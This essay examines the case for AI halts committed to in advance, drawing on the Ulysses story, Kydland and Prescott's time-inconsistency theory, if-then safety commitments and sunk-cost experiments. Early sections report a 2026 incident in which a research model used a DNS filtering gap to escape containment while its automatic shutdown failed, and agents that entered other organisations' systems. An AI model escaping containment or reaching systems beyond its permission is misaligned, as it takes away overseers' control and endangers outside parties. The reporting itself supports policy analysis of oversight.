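# Time inconsistency, sunk costs and the case for AI halts committed to in advance

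## What is a precommitted AI halt, and what is the argument for it?

A precommitted AI halt is an arrangement, made before any emergency, to stop an AI system or training run if certain conditions occur. A developer can make one by publishing a policy or building an automatic shutdown into its systems, and a government can make one by law or treaty. Advocates think the moment of danger is a bad time to decide whether to stop, because by then the developer has spent a great deal, its rivals are close behind, and the people in charge will find reasons to carry on. Critics answer that people can't write a good rule for a kind of failure they haven't seen yet.

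The decision to halt can concern a single training run. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training a research model in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. As TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and used it to reach an outside chatbot while working on a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

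The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) that OpenAI found the missing automatic stop had caused operational confusion. So the episode shows how a halt can fail mechanically, and those two and a half hours are not evidence that anyone was reluctant to stop an expensive run. OpenAI went on to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which was far more than the one run. Training resumed on 1 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

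### What stops, and what sets it off

A halt stops an AI activity, and its effects depend on which one. Stopping a training run leaves expensive hardware idle. The developer may later continue from a saved copy, or abandon that model's training and start a new run, as OpenAI planned to do after the September escape. A developer can also delay a run that has not begun. Anthropic did this in November 2026 when it postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

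Halting internal use means that a company's own staff and systems stop working with a model. IT Brief New Zealand described how OpenAI returned one model to limited internal use under controls that it had deliberately made conservative at first. Halting a public service cuts off paying customers. Halting running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) prevents further actions but doesn't undo what they have already done. In the July 2026 incident that OpenAI investigated, models under evaluation had already entered other organisations' systems. A promise to halt one of these activities doesn't necessarily cover the others, since a developer can withdraw a model from the public and keep using it internally.

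The trigger is the condition, stated in advance, that should cause the halt. Some triggers are events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Others are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In an automatic arrangement, software then stops the run without anyone's agreement, whereas a written promise still requires people to read the evidence, accept that the condition holds and give the order. OpenAI had an automatic arrangement on 20 September. When it broke down, the decision was left to human discretion, which means deciding at the time, on the evidence then available, whether to halt.

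The decision to restart is usually discretionary too. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic's postponement was entirely discretionary. No incident triggered it, smaller-scale research continued, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if progress on security disappointed him, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Any case for precommitment has to take into account that both companies halted something without a rule forcing them to.

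### Ulysses and the mast

To precommit is to act now so that a later choice becomes impossible or less attractive. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Then he plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to let him go, but two of them add more rope. The crew unties him once the ship is out of earshot.

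The details of Ulysses' arrangement matter more than the rope. The men who could free him cannot hear the song, so they aren't tempted. He has told them beforehand to ignore his later orders, and everyone knows when he will be untied. A company's promise to itself has none of these features unless someone builds them in. The executives who wrote the promise can usually rewrite it, and they are as exposed as anyone to the temptation to do so.

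Precommitments also vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) separates devices that make the unwanted choice more expensive, such as a retirement fund with a penalty for early withdrawal, from those that take the choice away by force, as the mast does. A fine for continuing past a trigger would be of the first kind. The "hardwired pause" that several researchers defend in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* is an extreme form of the second. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. A government that changed its mind would then be short of the hardware needed to train new models.

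Giving up options needs a justification. Jon Elster, the philosopher who made Ulysses the emblem of this subject, grants in *Ulysses Revisited* that people are right to want more options in most of everyday life. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, offers a useful test for the exceptions. He compares two people who expect their preferences to change. One is a modern Ulysses who plans to go home after work but expects to change his mind when friends call to him from a bar. The other is Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repellent and foresees that in a few years he will not. Only Ulysses has reason to settle the matter now, because he has grounds to distrust the judgment he will make outside the bar. Mark has no such grounds, since what is good for him really will be different.

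Much of the dispute over AI halts is about why a developer would change its mind about stopping once an alarm is raised. The change of mind may deserve respect if the staff facing the alarm understand the model better than the people who wrote the rule did, but not if they merely have more to lose by stopping. In a real emergency, both could easily be true.

Elster himself later stressed another limit of the Ulysses image. In *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. Even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his crew's ears. A legislature that orders AI companies to halt at a trigger is also binding others, so it needs the ordinary justification for regulation,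 which is harm to third parties, whether or not the companies distrust their own future judgment.

### If-then commitments

In AI policy, the main version of this idea is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

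Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Nobody can test for this ability directly, since that would involve making the weapon, so testers use easier tasks as stand-ins and the developer acts when the results suggest that the threshold is near.

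The halt in this scheme is a fallback, because a developer that has its safeguards ready in time never needs to stop. By 2024, several companies had written something similar into their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's framework at that time barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's framework left the choice of safeguards to case-by-case judgment.

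Karnofsky's reasons for such commitments are mostly practical. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on what to do if it comes, companies can plan their security work against a known target, and regulators can later adopt what has proved workable. These reasons don't assume that anyone will lose their nerve in an emergency. The argument for precommitment has a stronger conclusion, that the rule should prevail even when the people in charge have come to disagree with it. Karnofsky is cautious about this. He does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he accepts that early ones may need an escape clause, which would let a developer set the commitment aside, for example when a less careful rival is about to overtake it. He also thinks that risks which build up through many small incidents may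 be better handled by watching and reacting than by rules set in advance. The agent incidents of 2026 partly fit that description.

### The argument and its premises

Put as a series of steps, the case for a precommitted halt runs as follows.

1. People who must decide during an emergency will lean towards continuing, more than they or the public would have wanted beforehand.
2. Those who make the rules can foresee this.
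3. A commitment made beforehand can hold against the lean.
4. The errors that the rule causes cost less than the errors it prevents.

Some advocates think that events have already borne out the first two. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines conditions for a pause that somebody might have written in 2020, including an AI system that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. This is suggestive at best, because the post picks its conditions with hindsight. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show whether developers who kept going let their standards slide or learned that the early signs were less dangerous than they had sounded in 2020, which is the same question that Ulysses and Mark raised.

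The third premise depends partly on engineering, as the failed shutdown of 20 September shows, and partly on who has the authority to revoke the commitment. Anthropic's former policy contained what the news outlet Semafor called a "binary trigger" for stopping training, but the company later dropped it. A board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". If a company can revoke its own commitment to halt, the third premise fails even if the others are sound.

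A little arithmetic helps with the fourth. Suppose an alarm has gone off. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, C the cost of a halt, and L the loss if a real danger goes unchecked, and assume that halting averts the loss. Let d be the chance that people with discretion would carry on in spite of a real danger, and f the chance that they would carry on, rightly, through a false alarm, meaning a trigger that fires when continuing would have been the better choice. A rule that always halts has the lower expected cost when

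q × d × (L − C) > (1 − q) × f × C.

The left side is what the rule saves by overriding bad decisions to continue, and the right side is what it wastes by overriding good ones. If one alarm in twenty is real, and people would carry on through 30 percent of real dangers and 80 percent of false alarms, the rule is worth having only if the loss is more than about 52 times the cost of a halt. If one alarm in five is real, the figure falls to about 12. If people never carry on through a real danger, d is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the rule, so the argument depends heavily on the first premise. These numbers are invented, and the formula omits the missed emergency, a dangerous failure that no trigger detects. Still, because the result depends on the size of the loss, someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who expects a repairable accident can accept the same facts about human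 weakness and disagree about the rule.

### Three reasons why people might continue

Advocates often speak of "pressure" to continue as if it were one thing. At least three different mechanisms could produce it.

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in economics. Time inconsistency doesn't require an error of reasoning, as Gregory Kavka showed with a puzzle recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking gains you nothing. A developer's promise to halt could work the same way. The promise wins the trust of regulators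 and staff when it is made, so by the time the condition for halting is met, the developer already has that benefit and would only lose by halting. Better information or calmer staff would not help, since nobody is confused. The remedy is to change what the developer stands to lose by continuing, or to give someone else control of the halt.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency for people to put more into a failing course of action, especially one they chose themselves. The usual explanation is sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that no later choice can recover. Money a developer has already spent on a run is gone whether or not the run continues, so it should not affect the decision to continue. The remaining cost should, so a nearly complete run can be worth finishing. To counter this bias, it may be enough to give the decision to someone who did not launch the run and has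 no stake in proving it right. Developers can also decide before they spend the money, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next model.

Competition is a conflict between actors, so a developer may reason well, ignore what it has spent, want exactly what it wanted a year ago, and still continue because stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive gave this as a reason for dropping the pause commitment, saying that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Replacing the decision-maker would not help, because the replacement would face the same rivals. A rule that also binds the rivals might work, whether it is set by law, by treaty or by agreement among the companies. However, agreements among companies carry a legal risk in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the courts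 could treat a joint slowdown as competitors conspiring to restrict output.

The remedies can also conflict. A developer that binds itself to a halt when its rivals have not addresses its own time inconsistency but weakens its competitive position. An escape clause for when a rival is reckless eases the competitive problem, but someone has to judge whether the rival is close enough and reckless enough to justify using it. If the developer makes that judgment during the emergency, the decision is back with the people whose judgment the commitment was meant to replace.

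## What did Kydland and Prescott show, and does it apply to an AI halt?

A commitment to halt can be worth making even if the people whose judgment it replaces are calm, honest and well informed. Kydland and Prescott made the general argument about economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. The policymaker in their paper knows how the economy works, wants what the public wants and never changes her aims. She still does worse by choosing the best action again in each period than by following a rule, because other people act on what they expect her to do.

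Two periods are enough to show why. People make their choices in period one, and the policymaker acts in period two. By then the earlier choices are history, so under discretion she picks whatever does most good given what people have already done. Had she settled her policy in advance, she would also have weighed this:

(effect of the expected policy on people's earlier choices) × (effect of those choices on welfare).

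Discretion ignores the effect that expected policy has on welfare by changing people's choices. Kydland and Prescott show that discretion is therefore optimal only if that effect is zero, either because people's choices don't respond to the policy they expect or because those choices don't affect welfare. Anyone who wants to apply the result to AI has to check whether that effect is zero.

Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, stresses that nobody's tastes change in the modern theory of time inconsistency. The inconsistency arises because there is more than one decision-maker. Ulysses had a different problem, because what he wanted changed once he heard the Sirens' song. So the theory doesn't depend on executives losing their nerve in an emergency, and it isn't evidence that they do.

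### The flood plain

In Kydland and Prescott's simplest example, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, because protecting houses there would cost more than living there is worth. The government announces that it will not build a dam. People build houses there anyway, because they expect it to change its mind. Once the houses exist, a dam is worth its cost, so the government builds one. Each of the government's choices was reasonable given the facts at the time, but everyone would have been better off if it had been unable to build the dam, or if a law had kept people off the plain.

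King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, turned the story into a game. The figures here are invented but fit his assumptions. A household earns 10. Living on the plain is worth an extra 1 to it, but without a dam, floods cut its income to 4. A dam prevents the floods and costs every household 3 in tax, wherever it lives. If everyone stays away and the government builds nothing, each household has 10. If everyone moves in, each household has 5 without a dam and 8 with one, so the government builds it.

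King shows that a single household, deciding alone, would foresee the dam and the tax bill and stay away, choosing 10 over 8. When there are many households, no single one can change the government's decision. A household that expects the others to move in expects to pay for the dam wherever it lives, so it moves too and gets 8 instead of 7. If it expects the others to stay away, it expects no dam and stays away as well. Discretion therefore allows both a good outcome and a bad one, and households get whichever one they expect. A government could rule out the bad outcome by committing itself never to build the dam, or by making the residents of the plain pay for all of it.

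### The inflation case

The example that changed central banking concerns surprise inflation. People agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, turns out higher, labour is cheap in real terms, firms hire more, and output, y, rises above its normal level, yₙ:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ).

The central bank dislikes inflation, but it would also like output to be k above normal. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, suggests that the most plausible reason is that taxes discourage work and keep normal output too low. The bank's loss is

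½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Under discretion the bank chooses π after people have fixed their expectations. Substituting the first equation into the second and minimising over π, with πᵉ held constant, gives

π = λa[k − a(π − πᵉ)].

People understand the bank's position, so they expect the inflation they will get. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = λak. Output is at its normal level because nobody was surprised. A binding rule of zero inflation would have given the same output with no inflation.

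With λ = a = 1 and k = 2, discretion produces inflation of 2 and a loss of ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4, while the rule produces zero inflation and a loss of 2.

A mere promise of zero inflation would not achieve this. If people believed it, the bank's best choice would be inflation of 1, which would raise output by 1 and cut the loss to 1. People can work that out, so they wouldn't expect zero. They wouldn't expect 1 either, because the bank would then choose 1.5. The bank has no reason to surprise them only when they expect 2. A bank that cares more about output (a higher λ) ends up with more inflation and the same output.

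### An AI version

The following AI counterpart is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm sells an AI service that its customers use to run their businesses. The customers move first and act as one group. They can keep a fallback system, such as older software and staff who know how to use it, or drop it and save 1. Then, with probability ½, an alarm goes off. Continuing the service after the alarm does expected harm of 6. Halting it does harm of 2 if the customers kept their fallbacks and 10 if they did not. The firm counts everyone's gains and losses, so it is as public-spirited as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker.

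The expected totals are:

| | Customers keep fallbacks | Customers drop fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm halts after an alarm | −1 | −4 |
| Firm continues after an alarm | −3 | −2 |

Suppose the firm has discretion over whether to halt after an alarm. If customers kept their fallbacks, halting means a loss of 2 and continuing a loss of 6, so the firm halts. If they dropped them, the loss from halting rises to 10, so the firm continues, and by then that is the right decision. Customers foresee this and drop their fallbacks, since the firm will then never halt. The total is 1 − ½ × 6 = −2. Now suppose a binding rule makes the firm halt after every alarm. Dropping the fallbacks would save customers 1 but expose them to a loss of 10 in a halt, so they keep them. The firm halts when the alarm sounds, and the total is −½ × 2 = −1.

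If the customers act as one group, the example works only if they escape much of the harm from continuing. A group that bore all the losses from halting or continuing would choose well under discretion, like King's single household. If the customers bear all the losses from a halt, they will drop their fallbacks only when less than 4 of the 6 units of harm from continuing would fall on them. The rest must fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the system carries out. Separate customers may drop their fallbacks even if together they bear all the harm, because each expects the others to do so and the firm to continue.

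The rule does better than discretion only if the alarm is also fairly likely. If the alarm's probability were below ¼, the saving from dropping fallbacks would outweigh the additional harm. So the argument is weaker for rare disasters than for frequent alarms. As the harm rises from 6 towards 10, the break-even probability falls from ¼ towards ⅛. But above 10, the firm would halt after an alarm even if its customers had no fallbacks, so they would expect a halt anyway and the rule would change nothing.

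The customers also have to believe the rule before they choose. If they doubt it and drop their fallbacks, and the firm then halts, the total is −4, the worst in the table. A commitment would have this problem if the firm kept it secret or announced it only after customers had come to depend on its AI.

When customers believe the halt rule, it lowers the cost of a halt from 10 to 2. Anyone who compares the rule with discretion but treats that cost as fixed will miss this benefit. However, the firm could get the same benefit by requiring fallbacks in its contracts. Halting after an alarm would then cost only 2, so the firm would do it willingly, without a rule.

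Bank rescues suggest that this second approach may be more dependable. Governments want banks to expect no rescue, so that they take fewer risks. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* argues that a law against bailouts will not persuade banks, because legislators will repeal it in a crisis if the alternative is financial collapse. The US Congress created a rescue fund under that kind of pressure in 2008. The article recommends making it bearable to refuse a rescue, by requiring banks to hold more capital and preparing an orderly way to deal with those that fail. If hospitals or payment systems came to depend on an AI service without a fallback, a government or firm that had promised to halt it would face similar pressure.

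### Whose expectations matter?

Real customers may not reason like those in the example. A company might drop its old system because running two is expensive, without thinking about what its AI supplier would do after an alarm. In that case a promise to halt would not change its choice, at least until the promise became well known or a halt happened. The theory can't establish how many customers plan for a halt, which is an empirical question.

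Investors have more reason to think about halts. If they expect a developer to continue through alarms, they may lend it more against future revenue, and the debt makes a later halt more dangerous for the company. But investors' expectations can also be a reason to limit halts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes a similar problem with taxes on capital. A government may promise to tax capital lightly, but once people have saved and invested, it can raise the tax without reducing the capital that already exists. People foresee this and don't save. In the same way, a government free to halt any AI system at will might scare investors away from safe systems as well as dangerous ones. It could then gain from a rule that also specified when it would not order a halt.

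Staff decide how hard to look for signs of danger, and they may not look hard if they expect their employer to continue regardless of what they find. Regulators may delay writing a law because they trust a company's promise to halt. Once signs of danger appear, the company is tempted to break its promise, much as the central bank is. But Kydland and Prescott's policymaker shares the public's aims, and a company may not. A conflict of aims is an ordinary reason for regulation and doesn't depend on the 1977 argument.

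Expectations could even make a halt rule harmful. Customers who trust a firm to stop at the first sign of danger may check the system's work less carefully. The missing product in the two-period argument can therefore be negative or positive, and we can learn which only from evidence about how people respond.

If nobody acts on the expected halt policy, the product is zero and the theorem gives no reason to commit in advance. This is a serious problem for using it to defend commitments about training runs, because an unreleased model has no customers and outsiders may never learn that an alarm went off. The run that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to stop in September 2026 was of this kind. Investors and staff might still adjust to what they expect of such runs, but the connection is looser than for a public service that thousands of businesses use. Rivals' reactions to a halt raise a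 separate problem of competition. Apart from these reactions, the case for binding a training run has to rest mostly on the claim that people judge badly under pressure, a possibility Kydland and Prescott deliberately assumed away.

The theory fits better where a regulator can order the halt and developers are the ones who form expectations. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, imagine bank supervisors who say they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets. When a bank falls below that line, the supervisors are tempted to leave it open to avoid the cost of liquidation. Bankers who expect this leniency hold less capital to begin with. Likewise, a developer that expected its regulator to relent would have less reason to spend money on safeguards that keep it from triggering a halt.

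### Rules that respond to circumstances

A 1991 US law limited bank supervisors' discretion but did not require them to treat every bank alike. According to Buol and Vaughan, supervisors can still use their judgment while a bank's capital is above certain thresholds, but the law requires specific responses below them. A rule in this sense is a plan, fixed beforehand, for what to do in each circumstance. One such plan is never to give flood relief. Another is to pay every flood victim 10 percent of the property's earlier value, wherever the house stands.

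Kydland and Prescott allow for this too, by letting a policy depend on whatever people can observe. "Halt if the alarm sounds and otherwise continue" is such a rule, and a more detailed one might require a full halt for some alarms and restricted internet access for others. McCallum (2010) makes the same point about central banks in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*. Their rule can respond to output as well as inflation, provided they keep to it whether the economy is strong or weak.

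Following a responsive rule can still mean doing things that look pointless at the time. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) work out an ideal rule for a central bank that gains more from surprise inflation in some periods, such as wars, than in others. Under this rule, the bank creates inflation when the gain is unusually large. It also has to create deflation when the gain is small, so that people don't expect inflation on average, even though zero inflation would be better for everyone at that moment. A halt rule would have a similar drawback, since a developer would sometimes have to stop for an alarm it was fairly sure was false to keep the rule believable.

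The choice of circumstances also matters. "Build a dam wherever there are houses" is a definite rule, but it leads people to build houses on the flood plain. A rule to halt "unless customers would suffer badly" would have the same flaw, because customers could prevent a halt by dropping their fallbacks. A halt rule should therefore depend on evidence of danger, not on how heavily people have chosen to rely on the system. It also helps if outsiders can check the evidence. A promise to halt when risk becomes "unacceptable" leaves the company with discretion to decide what is acceptable when the time comes.

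Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences accepts that a fixed rate of inflation or a fixed exchange rate may do worse than discretion, because it prevents any response to unforeseen events. Kydland and Prescott also suggested making rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". People who want precommitted AI halts need a rule that holds during an emergency, which is nearly the reverse. The 1977 paper doesn't show that such a rule would be wise. Kydland and Prescott recommended using tested theory to predict how a rule will perform before anyone adopts it, and they thought economics did not yet have a good enough theory of the business cycle. AI developers are hardly better able to predict how people will respond to a halt rule.

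### Can reputation or restraint do the work of a rule?

A central bank deals with the same public year after year, so it may keep its promises even without a rule. Barro and Gordon suppose that if the bank surprises people with inflation, they expect the high discretionary rate in the next period and trust the bank again after that. In the numerical case above, breaking a promise of zero inflation cuts this year's loss from 2 to 1 but raises next year's from 2 to 4. The bank will therefore keep its promise if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's.

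Barro and Gordon's own model has a slightly different loss function, under which the threat of losing trust for one period is not enough to sustain zero inflation. Reputation can at best sustain an outcome between the ideal rule and discretion, and that outcome moves closer to discretion as the bank cares less about the future. Still, Fischer points out that societies deal with such temptations all the time. Governments could raise money by a surprise tax on wealth but rarely do so openly, and by the 1980s the central banks of Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low while retaining discretion.

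An AI firm might build a reputation for halting in the same way. Suppose the fallback example repeats every year, and customers have dropped their fallbacks when an alarm sounds. Halting costs 10 and continuing costs 6, so halting would cost the firm an extra 4 now. If the halt convinced customers to keep fallbacks from then on, the expected total would improve by 1 in every later year. Halting is worthwhile only if the firm values each year at least 80 percent as much as the year before. A company that was short of money, or afraid of losing its lead before next year, might value later years less than that.

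Reputation also restrains policymakers least when the stakes are highest. In Barro and Gordon's model, a war or similar emergency increases the temptation to break the rule and can make the policymaker care less about the future. Reputation stops working entirely if everyone knows when the last round will be. The policymaker has no future trust to protect in that round, so nobody expects them to keep the rule, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. A developer that believed its next model would decide the race might see its situation as much like a last round.

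Chari notes that reputation sustains good policy only if people change their beliefs sharply after even a small departure from it. The public can read inflation figures, but it usually cannot tell whether an AI company ignored a trigger or honestly judged that the evidence fell short of it. It therefore may not know when to withdraw its trust.

A sensible policymaker may not need the threat of lost trust. McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a central bank with no way of binding itself can still avoid the inflationary bias. It is free to stop attempting surprises that the public will anticipate, and can still respond to booms and slumps. American experience offers some support. Money and Banking reports that US inflation averaged 5.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 percent from 1990 onwards, although the Federal Reserve didn't announce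 a numerical target until 2012.

Restraint works once people expect it, but a central bank has to accept losses while it convinces them. If people in the numerical case expect inflation of 2 and the bank delivers zero, output falls to 2 below normal and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been under ordinary discretion. The bank has to be patient enough to bear that loss and to persuade people that future policymakers will do the same. McCallum himself says that the bias is stronger the more impatient the policymaker is, and he wants central banks shielded from daily political pressure for that reason. AI companies can also show restraint, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next model. But one voluntary delay, made when no alarm had sounded, gives a customer little basis for predicting what the company would do after an alarm about a service that earns most of its revenue.

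*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* also argues that a contract in which the government penalises the central bank for inflation only moves the problem from the bank to the government, which is tempted by the same short-term gains and may not want to enforce the contract. Similarly, a company that lets its board waive a halt rule has moved the decision from the executives to the directors. Unless the directors have less to lose from a halt than the executives do, customers and regulators have no more reason to believe in the rule than if the executives could waive it themselves.

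## Do people continue because of what they have already spent?

The case for committing a developer in advance to halt a training run depends mostly on psychology, particularly the claim that people who have put money and reputation into a project keep it going when they should stop. Psychologists have tested this claim since the 1970s. They have good evidence that some people make this mistake, but much weaker evidence about how often and why, and some apparent mistakes turn out to be sound reasoning.

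### Staw's experiment and its replications

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. One of the company's two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, received $10 million for research and development. The students then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions.

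Staw varied who made the first investment and how it turned out. Some students chose it themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it, and the division that got the money either recovered or kept losing. Students who had backed a losing division gave it more than students whose choice had done well gave theirs, and far more than students who had inherited a losing division. Students who only thought that a weak division needed help would have given it the same amount whoever had picked it. The difference between those who chose the losing division and those who inherited it therefore suggests that people keep investing partly to justify their own first decision, which psychologists call self-justification.

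Later attempts to replicate the result have failed or only partly succeeded. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only the condition in which the effect should be strongest, where participants were responsible for a choice that had turned out badly. They found no escalation. Some participants cut the losing division's share, and the others split the money about evenly.

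The largest failed replication is Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 425 people and analysed the 365 who answered neither too quickly nor too slowly. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better. Having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad results (p = 0.70). People who were good with numbers, or inclined to check their first impressions, behaved much like everyone else.

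This result is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, but the crucial comparison involves only the people who saw their product fail. If the four groups were about equal, there were roughly 90 people on each side of that comparison, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not much less. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which the students in Staw's study briefly justified their first choice in writing. They omitted it because writing a justification also makes people remember the material better. But if self-justification drives the effect, they may have removed part of its cause.

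The open-science organisation FORRT keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry on Staw, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one other attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, which FORRT classes as mixed. Since then, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) has reported partial support for Staw from a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

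It is also uncertain when the effect occurs. Białek and colleagues cite one experiment in which German participants escalated their commitment and Chinese participants didn't. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but it can occur without them. These experiments can't support the claim that every executive who launched a training run will persist with it.

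### Theatre tickets, ski trips and a plane

Money already spent might influence people even when they have no bad decision to defend. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran ten experiments on this, nearly all of them questionnaires for college students. In one, students imagined being president of an airline with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a radar-proof plane that is faster and much more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money. Arkes and Blumer asked another group of 60 whether to spend $1 million on starting such a plane when the better rival was already on sale, and only 10 said yes.

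Of the students asked, 85 percent would finish the plane and 17 percent would start it. Arkes and Blumer attribute the gap to sunk cost, but the first group would get a $10 million plane for a final payment of about $1 million, while the second would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and asked 60 more students about a plane that would cost $10 million from scratch. Of these, 10 said yes, again 17 percent. The planes were now comparable, but the new group would have to pay the full $10 million, while the first group had only about $1 million left to pay. If the finished plane would have brought in more than $1 million, the students who wanted to finish it were right. The scenario hints that it would sell poorly, so sunk cost probably explains some of the gap, but these answers don't show how much.

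Their ski-trip question seems to avoid this problem. You have paid $100 for a weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. They turn out to be on the same weekend, and you can't return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 (54 percent) chose Michigan, the trip they were supposed to like less. Arkes and Blumer told a different group that they had won a free trip and could choose between the same two places, with the same prices and preference for Wisconsin. These students had spent nothing, yet 44 of 86 (51 percent) chose Michigan. Perhaps many students assumed that the more expensive trip was better, despite the stated preference for Wisconsin.

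Arkes and Blumer also used the original ski question to test whether economics lessons help, and they don't seem to. Of 61 economics students who had come across the idea of sunk cost that term, 20 chose Michigan, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that its executives are immune to the fallacy because they know it by name. But only about a third of all the students in this experiment chose Michigan, well below the 54 percent in the first one.

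One of the ten experiments involved real money. Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of a theatre season ticket a discount of $2 or $7 on the $15 price. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the result only just passed a lenient statistical test. If the size of the sunk cost is what matters, the $7 discount would also be expected to cut attendance more than the $2 one, but the two had about the same effect.

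*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a tighter test, in which subjects worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a dominant one, meaning a ticket that no sensible person could think worse. Twenty-three percent kept the ticket they had worked for. People tend to overvalue whatever they own, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect. The result is better evidence than the ski trips that some people honour sunk costs, though it is also evidence that most people ignore them when the choice is clear enough.

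### Why would anyone persist?

If people persist in order to justify themselves, a developer can give the decision to someone who did not launch the run. The plane experiment suggests that this would remove only part of the problem. Arkes and Blumer repeated it with a company called Acme in place of "you", so the students had nothing of their own to justify. In this version, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) would finish a plane already under way, and 2 of 37 (5 percent) would start one. Having a project under way raised support by about 58 points, compared with 69 points when students imagined being the company's president, so most of the effect remained.

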